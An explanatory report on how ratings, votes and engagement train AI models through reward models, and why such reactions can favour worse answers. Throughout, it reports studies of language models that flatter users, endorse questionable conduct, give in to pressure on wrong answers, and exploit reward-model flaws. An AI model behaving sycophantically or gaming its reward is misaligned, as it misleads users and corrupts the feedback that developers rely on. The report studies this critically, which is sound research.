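# When users' reactions are a poor guide to what an AI model should have done

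## What are user reactions, and how do they come to train a model?

A user reaction is anything a person does in response to an AI model's answer that a company can record, such as a rating, a vote, a reply, a return visit, or leaving. Companies use these reactions to compare models and train new ones, assuming that people tend to favour the better answer, but sometimes people favour the worse one. On LMArena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote between the answers, one visitor asked about the sizes of baking pans. The first model said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The second correctly explained that their volumes differ, but the visitor voted for the first. At equal depth, the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much, since its base covers 117 square inches against about 64. Surge AI, which published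 the case in an attack on the website, sells human ratings, so it has a commercial interest in making free votes look bad, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

### The kinds of reaction

The simplest kind of reaction is a press of the thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart button beneath an answer. A press directly shows only that one user felt strongly enough about one answer to react, and few users do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) puts the share of users who give thumbs ratings at 1 to 3%. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta counted hearts on about 0.1% of the messages that the company's chatbot sent. The hearts clustered in companionable talk, recommendations and personal writing, so a correct answer about a tax deadline may never get one. Users also often left a heart to end a conversation on a warm note.

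Users have to do more to vote between two answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described in *Chatbot Arena* how the website that later became LMArena collects these votes. Visitors type any prompt they like, read two answers side by side, and choose one, or press "tie" or "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting. LMArena doesn't pay visitors or pressure them when they are unsure. A vote records which of two answers one reader preferred when they voted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that it doesn't show why or how strongly the reader preferred that answer, or whether they had personal taste or the public good in mind.

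Companies also pay raters to compare answers, usually under written guidelines. These raters don't need the answers themselves, and they judge quality by someone else's definition. They can have time to check facts. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge some of the website's votes, the students spent three to five minutes on each pair and could use a search engine. Ordinary rating work is more rushed, and pay, training and task design all affect its quality.

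People also react through what they type next. Researchers call this implicit feedback, because nobody asked for a rating. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, reviewed 223 conversations by hand and found 101 such messages in 77 of them. In 37 the user repeated or rephrased the request, in 24 asked for clarification, in 18 pointed out an error and how to fix it, and in 13 complained without saying what was wrong. Only 9 contained thanks or praise. Users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer. A follow-up message therefore shows what the user wanted next, and we can only infer what it implies about the previous answer. A rephrased request may mean that the model answered badly or that the user worded the first request badly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User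 Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that users' requests are often ambiguous to begin with.

Continued use is the easiest reaction to record. A company can log whether the user sends another message, comes back the next day, or is still active a week later. At Meta, users whose rate of heart reactions was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is a correlation, and many things besides the quality of answers keep people in a conversation, including speed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website similar to LMArena and found that each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Users also leave when they have got everything they came for.

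### From reactions to training

The standard way of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first produce a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect people's preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

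The second step usually uses pairs of answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's conversations with language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since such things change. The participant preferred the second answer. The training data keeps only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

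To get from many such choices to a score for each answer, developers assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give a preference rate of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. To fit the scores, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. LMArena ranks models by the same method, with one score per model instead of one per answer.

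The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The scores have no fixed zero point, and no level above which an answer counts as good. If both answers in a pair are false, one of them still wins, and the fitting procedure treats that win exactly as it would if the winning answer were true.

Developers need the reward model because nobody can rate every answer a model might give. They typically build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. Once fitted, it can score answers that no person has seen, using whatever features of the text were associated with winning. If long or confident answers won more often in the data, length and confidence will tend to raise the score, whatever the voters' reasons were.

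Training on single reactions works slightly differently, because there is no pair of responses to compare. Han and colleagues labelled a million of the chatbot's responses by whether a user had given each one a heart, then trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They used its scores alongside those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which they had trained on comparisons by expert raters.

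The reinforcement learning itself is a loop. The language model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

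where τ (the Greek letter tau) sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

Human reactions are one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the model for being correct. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and qualities that are hard to quantify. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers as separate considerations in choosing reward signals. OpenAI published the post after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it had trained with thumbs ratings as an additional reward.

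### Liking an answer, and the answer being right

OpenAI's list separates whether the user liked a response from whether it was the right response, while a vote combines the two. Reactions show fairly directly whether the user liked it, but judging whether it was right requires a standard from outside the reaction. For some requests, such as a limerick for the user's own amusement, the user's enjoyment is the standard. For most others, at least one of four further standards applies.

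Truth is the clearest example of something users' reactions can miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims in the answers, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, who had asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, considered the accurate replies propaganda. These cases are too few to give a rate, but they are striking because truthfulness was what PRISM's 1,500 participants most often asked for when they described in their own words how an AI should behave, with 49% mentioning it.

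Users' choices can also conflict with their own considered goals. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events. One answer included an admission that ChatGPT might not know, the other gave false information, and the instructions explained this difference in advance. People preferred the falsehood in about 70% of 355 choices. A second group, who also had to judge afterwards whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, picked the falsehood 68% of the time. Yet the same group rated the importance of ChatGPT giving only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and of its giving information even if incorrect at 1.25. The participants were paid online workers with no use for the answers, so the experiment probably overstates how often people with a real question would choose the falsehood.

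The third standard is later outcomes, which most reactions come too early to reflect. The visitor who voted on cake pans, for example, did so before pouring any batter. The fourth standard is the interests of other people, who usually can't give feedback. Someone who receives a convincing scam message can't rate the model that helped write it.

In this report, a reaction's normative weight means how far it counts as evidence of what the model should have done, as opposed to how the user felt. This weight depends on the standard used to judge the response. A thumbs up on a medical answer may be strong evidence that the explanation was clear but very weak evidence that the dose was correct. Reactions can be favorable or unfavorable and responses can be good or bad, which gives four cases.

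| | Favourable reaction | Unfavourable reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The right response | Sound approval: a participant picks the answer that names Ramaphosa | False disapproval: a user marks down a refusal that was correct |
| A response worse than an available alternative | False approval: a visitor votes for the wrong answer about cake pans | Sound disapproval: a user points out a real error |

A company can tell from its logs which column a reaction belongs to, but not which row. When a user votes for a wrong answer over a right one, both errors occur together, because the vote counts as false approval of the wrong answer and false disapproval of the right one. Evaluator error means a mistaken judgement of quality, but neither of these errors has to involve one. The people who chose a falsehood after reading that it was false, for example, liked it without misjudging its accuracy.

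Estimates of how often users misjudge answers vary. When Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge a sample of votes, the experts agreed with voters 73 to 83% of the time and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed the gap of 5 to 10 points mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The votes in the Chiang study compared a strong model with two weaker ones, which probably made the better answer easier to spot. Surge AI has a commercial interest and did not explain how it chose its votes. Both results leave room for many mistaken votes.

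### Why more data need not help

When many people vote, one kind of mistake, the random slip, rarely changes which answer wins. Suppose 70% of readers would choose the better of two answers, but one voter in five presses the wrong button by accident. The better answer then gets 62% of the votes (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Its lead shrinks, but with enough votes it still wins almost every time. Experiments support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that when researchers randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of the training data, the reward models grew less confident, but their performance held steady up to a point.

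When voters' mistakes lean in one direction, adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter decides independently and has a 55% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority of 100 voters is wrong about 82% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same arithmetic to favour large juries, but it assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. The voters don't have to influence one another for this to happen. It is enough that the same feature of the answer, such as a confident tone, tempts each of them a little.

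By the Bradley-Terry formula, the same 55% of votes gives the wrong answer a lead of about 0.2 points, and further votes only make that estimate more precise. In the ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem above, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of giving the leading answer rather than the other by e^(*d*/τ). With τ at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the multiplier is about 7.4. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the wrong one about 88% of the time.

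Leanings of this sort can come from outside the text. The French website that Chen and colleagues studied chose at random whether to answer a repeated question with a stored reply, which appeared all at once, or a fresh one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it. Across 265 texts that visitors saw both ways, the identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared at once. The website's designers had expected speed to help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a similar risk among paid raters. They hypothesize that if stressful working conditions shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, the shift will survive averaging and may enter the reward model. They propose a way to test this but have not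 measured the effect.

A developer cannot easily tell from the votes alone whether users were right. A 55-to-45 split among 1,000 people looks the same whether the 55% were right or wrong. Inferring what people really want from their behaviour requires some assumption about the mistakes they make.

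## Do people reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests support. Most people enjoy agreement, so sycophancy could easily bias votes in one direction, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct that bias. Researchers first looked for this effect in the choices of paid raters and later ran experiments in which people talked to a model about their own lives.

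### Evidence from paid raters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had used in training. A paid rater had chosen the better answer in each pair. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic themselves, had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the raters' choices, splitting answer A's lead over answer B, *s*, into one part for each feature:

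*s* = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature in raters' choices, so the weights show which features raters tended to prefer. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a full reward model trained on the same data.

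Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. That is a small effect on one vote, but it is about as large as the 55-to-45 lean that misleads large majorities. Truthful answers also won more often, other things being equal. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so these results alone don't show that raters approved of worse answers.

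In a second, more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing replies, because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time.

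The researchers also showed the agreeing replies and the explained corrections to crowdworkers, five for each pair. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and the false beliefs were somebody else's, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them. When they chose an agreeing reply, they were probably misjudging a persuasive text. To find out whether people favour flattery of themselves, researchers need raters with a personal stake in the answer.

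### Advice about one's own conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, recruited such people. They began by measuring how often models take the user's side. They gathered 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist, and put the same requests to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GPT-4o then sorted the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done. The researchers defined the endorsement rate as

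endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + replies that explicitly declined to endorse)

The human replies had an endorsement rate of 39%. The preprint reports that the models' average was 47% higher, which its abstract rounds to 50%. The widely quoted figure of 49% comes from the version that *Science* published in March 2026. The 47% is a gap in percentage points, which puts the models' rate at 86%, whereas a relative increase of 47% would put it at about 57%. This is clear from the preprint's chart, which labels each model's difference from the 39% baseline. A neighbouring panel does the same with a baseline of 0%, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The 49% is also a gap in percentage points if the journal version kept the same measure.

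The 86% covers only replies that took an explicit stance, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027. Most of the others gave advice without commenting on the user's conduct, or endorsed it only by implication. Cheng and colleagues tried several other ways of counting, and in all of them models endorsed users far more often than people did. The human replies were also an unusual sample, because columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit comments may well be blunter than a friend.

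The researchers then tested cases where endorsement was harder to defend. They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on every post had found the poster at fault, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers also tested several thousand statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm, and the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a stance. (This rate is unrelated to the 47-point gap.) The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the exact rates describe models that companies have since replaced.

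Two experiments measured how such endorsement affects people. In one, 804 participants read a dispute from the forum and imagined that they were the poster. Half then read a reply that took the poster's side, and half read one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. All participants then answered the same questions, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was among participants the model agreed with.

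| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right their own behaviour was | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People who talked to the agreeing model about their own conflict rated themselves about one point closer to "right" on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of its replies only about half a point higher. Even a ratings difference that small can affect training. Agreeableness, gender and experience with AI had some effect on how people answered, but the researchers found no trait that protected people from the model's influence.

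The imagined disputes are better evidence of false approval because the forum's verdict provides a standard besides the participant's own opinion, though a rough one, since it rests on one popular comment. The real conflicts have no such standard. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous types of dispute, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the model told to find fault gave them worse advice, and they were right to rate it lower.

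### Liking praise or disliking criticism

The instruction to find fault also makes the ratings hard to interpret. If people rate an agreeing model above one that calls them unjustified, they may like the agreement or just resent the accusation. To separate these explanations, an experiment needs a model that neither agrees with people nor accuses them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The neutral model stayed impartial and set out several perspectives, while the sycophantic model agreed with the user and supported their reasoning. Both had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so the sycophantic model had no advantage in friendliness. In one of their five experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the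 two models and rated the support they had received. The sycophantic model scored higher for recognising their strengths, by 0.73 standard deviations, and for understanding and care, by 0.54. It also left people more certain of what to do next. The two models did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives.

So people do reward agreement itself, even when the alternative is impartial and equally polite. They mainly reward it for how it makes them feel. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, unlabeled and in random order, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose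 the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that ranked the models by these choices would put the sycophantic one first, although 45% of the participants preferred another model.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. This doesn't contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who asked about willingness to apologise rather than blame. But part of the difference they found may come from the accusing model making people more willing to apologise, with the agreeing model having less effect than the table suggests.

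For companies, the most important comparison is with a commercial chatbot in its default state, since that is what people rate. Hall and Hart included one in an experiment published online in October 2026 by the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. This account follows Lee (2026), a Korean blog article titled *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions.

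People who had the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who had the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was close to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought. Hall and Hart take this as a sign that people's wish for validation has shaped the models. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't test it, because it shows how the default chatbot affects people, not how it came to be that way. As Lee points out, the experiment also didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Feeling that they had learned more and writing longer messages are signs that people put in more effort, but they could still have reached a bad conclusion.

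Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern outside personal advice. They tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three sets of instructions and with none (the default). The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The "soft" sycophantic version was told to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the "hard" one to agree even when that made it less accurate. In the first test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the hard sycophantic version 8.7%.

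Then 200 people debated three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 used one to improve emails they had written, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and less trustworthy than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. The finished emails, graded by another AI model, did not differ significantly in quality either.

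Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed small differences, but their results suggest that people penalise disagreement more clearly than they reward extra flattery. The default model was already agreeable. On a benchmark where users state an opinion on a disputed research question, it sided with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard sycophantic one. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to make the default more flattering, but a strong reason not to make it more accurate. The ratings don't show that participants approved of particular errors, because the accuracy scores come from the simulated conversations and questions like the four-day week often have no correct answer.

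### Whether people notice

The conversations about real conflicts suggest that many people who approved of flattery did not recognise it. When Cheng and colleagues asked for impressions of the sycophantic model, participants called it "objective" and "fair" and praised its "honest assessment". They mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the accusing model. Each participant had talked to only one model. In the experiment where people tried three, those who chose the challenging model credited it with objectivity. This suggests that agreement is easier to spot next to an alternative, which users don't have when they give a single answer a thumbs up.

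One reason people miss flattery is that selective agreement looks like evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In a simplified case, a user has to work out a hidden rule for choosing numbers and suspects that it is "multiples of four" when it is "even numbers". An agreeable chatbot offers true examples of the rule, but picks ones that also fit the user's guess, such as 8, 20 and 36. Between 1 and 100 there are 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers, so a random draw is twice as likely to produce any one of these examples under the wrong rule as under the true one. If the user takes the examples for random draws, each one should double their odds in favour of the wrong rule. After five examples, the odds are 32 times what they were at the start, but the user has learned nothing about whether the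 guess is right, because the chatbot selected the examples to fit it.

In the experiment that accompanies this analysis, people tried to discover a rule with or without a chatbot's help. Among those who received random sequences that fitted the true rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used a default chatbot. The default chatbot had effects indistinguishable from those of a chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess. People who use such a chatbot might rate it highly without being vain, because as far as they can tell it has given them good evidence that they were right.

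People who notice flattery often dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users reacted on finding that the model would validate almost any position. Some concluded that its feedback was meaningless, because they could no longer tell which praise to believe. Others had gained confidence in a piece of work from that praise, and lost their motivation when they realised it was flattery. The public backlash against the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 also shows that users can object to flattery in large numbers. But these complaints come only from people who noticed the flattery, so a company can't use them to work out how many others gave a thumbs up without noticing it.

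Early research on sycophancy could not show whether people reward flattery, because it mostly did not study people's reactions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed how researchers measured sycophancy between 2022 and 2024. Some studies told a model about an invented user and checked whether its answers shifted to suit that person. Some asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and counted retractions. Others planted misleading keywords in the question, paired an image with a false description, or had a second model grade the replies. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. The only one that used human raters asked them about the model's overall performance.

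Batzner and colleagues argue that such tests can mistake other behaviour for sycophancy. A model that drops a correct answer when someone questions it may just be unreliable, and one that adapts to an invented user may be personalising its answers as the user would want. They recommend a term such as "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured how people perceive the answers. Some later experiments have measured this. In the longest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, participants rated how far their model had validated and challenged them, and the ratings matched the instructions. But the rates for the 11 commercial models still depend on how GPT-4o sorted the replies.

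How users perceive a response helps explain why ratings go up. It is less useful for deciding whether the response was sycophantic in the sense used here, which depends on the facts and the user's interests. Flattery that users don't notice distorts ratings more than obvious flattery, because users who recognize flattery can mark it down.

### When warmth is the right response

Some warm answers deserve the approval they get. If someone asks for comfort after a bad day and the answer comforts them, it has served them well, and their rating is good evidence of that. Some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* said validation had helped them or someone close to them, and some compared it to what a therapist does. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper, accepts that praise from a model can give emotional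 support in the short term but warns of dependence in the long term.

Readers often can't tell warranted warmth from sycophancy by the words alone. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies, "You did what is right for you." The reply is accurate and kind if the user did nothing wrong, but sycophantic if they lied to a friend, even though it contradicts what they said. The user may give it a grateful thumbs up in either case.

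One way to detect flattery is to change something about the user that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes too. Sharma and colleagues asked models for feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions, sometimes adding that the user had written the text and sometimes that they hadn't. The models gave warmer feedback on texts that users claimed as their own or said they liked. The text was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the difference. Naveed and Fain used a similar test for personal disputes. They gave a model two accounts of the same conflict, from opposing sides, and counted how often it told both people they were not at fault. This kind of test can miss flattery, because a model that praises every poem extravagantly, whoever wrote it, would pass.

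A model can also be warm without endorsing anything. In the experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote every reply in two styles, one machine-like and one in the tone of a close friend. The friendly style made no difference to how right people thought they were, which depended on whether the reply took their side. Replies that took their side also made them more willing to use the model again, but this increase was smaller when the replies were friendly. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers call the effects of style modest. If it holds up, developers could regain some of the approval they lose through honest criticism by phrasing the criticism kindly. Kind phrasing has limits, though. Naveed and Fain told their objective version to be respectful, and people still found it less respectful than the other versions.

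### What ratings from one conversation can show

In most of these experiments, participants gave ratings straight after a single session. Such ratings are good evidence of whether a conversation was pleasant, easy and reassuring, but they can't show whether the advice was sound or what came of it. For instance, at the end of the session Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to apologise, but not whether they later did.

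People can continue to favor a sycophantic model after repeated use. The longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks, long enough for any novelty to wear off. After each session, users of the sycophantic model reported feeling better and more understood than users of the neutral model did, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to act on the advice. These differences persisted over the three weeks. The gap in feeling understood even grew, although the model kept no memory of earlier conversations.

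The researchers also asked about life outside the chat. Users of the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Users of the neutral model felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic model, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. By the end, users of the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

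The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory before they began, so the finding needs to be replicated. But a company that collected a rating after each conversation would have had three weeks of consistent evidence that the sycophantic model was better. It would have found the drop only by asking users about something other than the conversation.

For some users the consequences are much larger than a fifth of a point. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI, of whom 44.1% had used it for mental health or psychological counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship. Such decisions may take months to judge, long after any rating the user gave the conversation. The survey doesn't show how many of them were mistakes,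 or whether flattery played a part.

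## Do people notice when a confident answer is wrong?

Readers can approve of a wrong answer, even one that doesn't flatter them, because they don't notice the error. Some have no way to check the answer, like a patient asking how two drugs interact. Others could check it but don't have the time. Many also judge accuracy by what they can see at a glance, such as fluent prose, length, tidy formatting or a confident tone.

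### A confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tests whether an answer's tone affects how well people spot its factual errors. The researchers gave five language models everyday tasks, such as summarising a news article or explaining how to make sloe gin, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

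| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Researchers counted the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowdworkers counted the fewest. The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

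These ratios are rough. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so the researchers' error rates are based on very few errors, from about 6 in the cautious answers to about 14 in the assertive ones. The researchers also acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The instruction affected length as well as tone, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the difference in length can't explain why crowdworkers found fewer errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained more.

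Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors either. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different question, and the workers marked it down more than 97% of the time. They could spot an irrelevant answer by reading it, but to find a factual error they had to look things up. They were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair and its list of possible faults.

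The workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though putting an answer under the wrong question doesn't make its facts any less true. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it guide their judgement of particular faults. If so, people could be less likely to question the facts in a polished answer.

Even when people mark an error, it may lower the answer's rating only a little. A separate group of workers scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusing a reasonable request did. More assertive answers also got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although this may be partly because better answers sound more assured.

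### A longer explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose a mix of easy and hard questions, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

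The models' own probabilities gave some information about which answers to trust. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so on multiple-choice questions the researchers could measure the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

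To compare people with these internal probabilities, the researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities favoured the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations favoured it only 59 to 60% of the time. These readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

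In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the measure above with long explanations and 57% with the single line, a difference that could be due to chance.

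Participants' confidence in an answer fell considerably when the model said "I am not sure" and fell less when it said "I am somewhat sure." When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can reasonably treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy when the tone matches the model's chances of being right. The model's ordinary explanations conveyed much less about how likely an answer was to be right.

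People who doubt a model's answer don't necessarily have a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, and a company that asked them for a thumbs up or down would have learned little about accuracy.

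### Formatting and vocabulary on a public voting site

Participants in these experiments judged answers to other people's questions, but style is also associated with the choices of people who ask their own questions on public voting sites. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's voting site. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula so that an answer's chance of winning depended on its style as well as on which model wrote it. Otherwise, if a generally strong model often used bold text, its wins would make bold text seem more attractive to voters than it is.

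Two style features stood out when all were considered together. An answer with one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The increase was 16.8% for a more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of different words in each run of 50, and 8.3% for greater length. Each effect is small. In an otherwise even match, the answer would get about 52.6% of the votes with more bold text, 53.9% with a more varied vocabulary and 52% with greater length.

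Together, though, such effects can greatly change a ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third place to 24th, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for every measured feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

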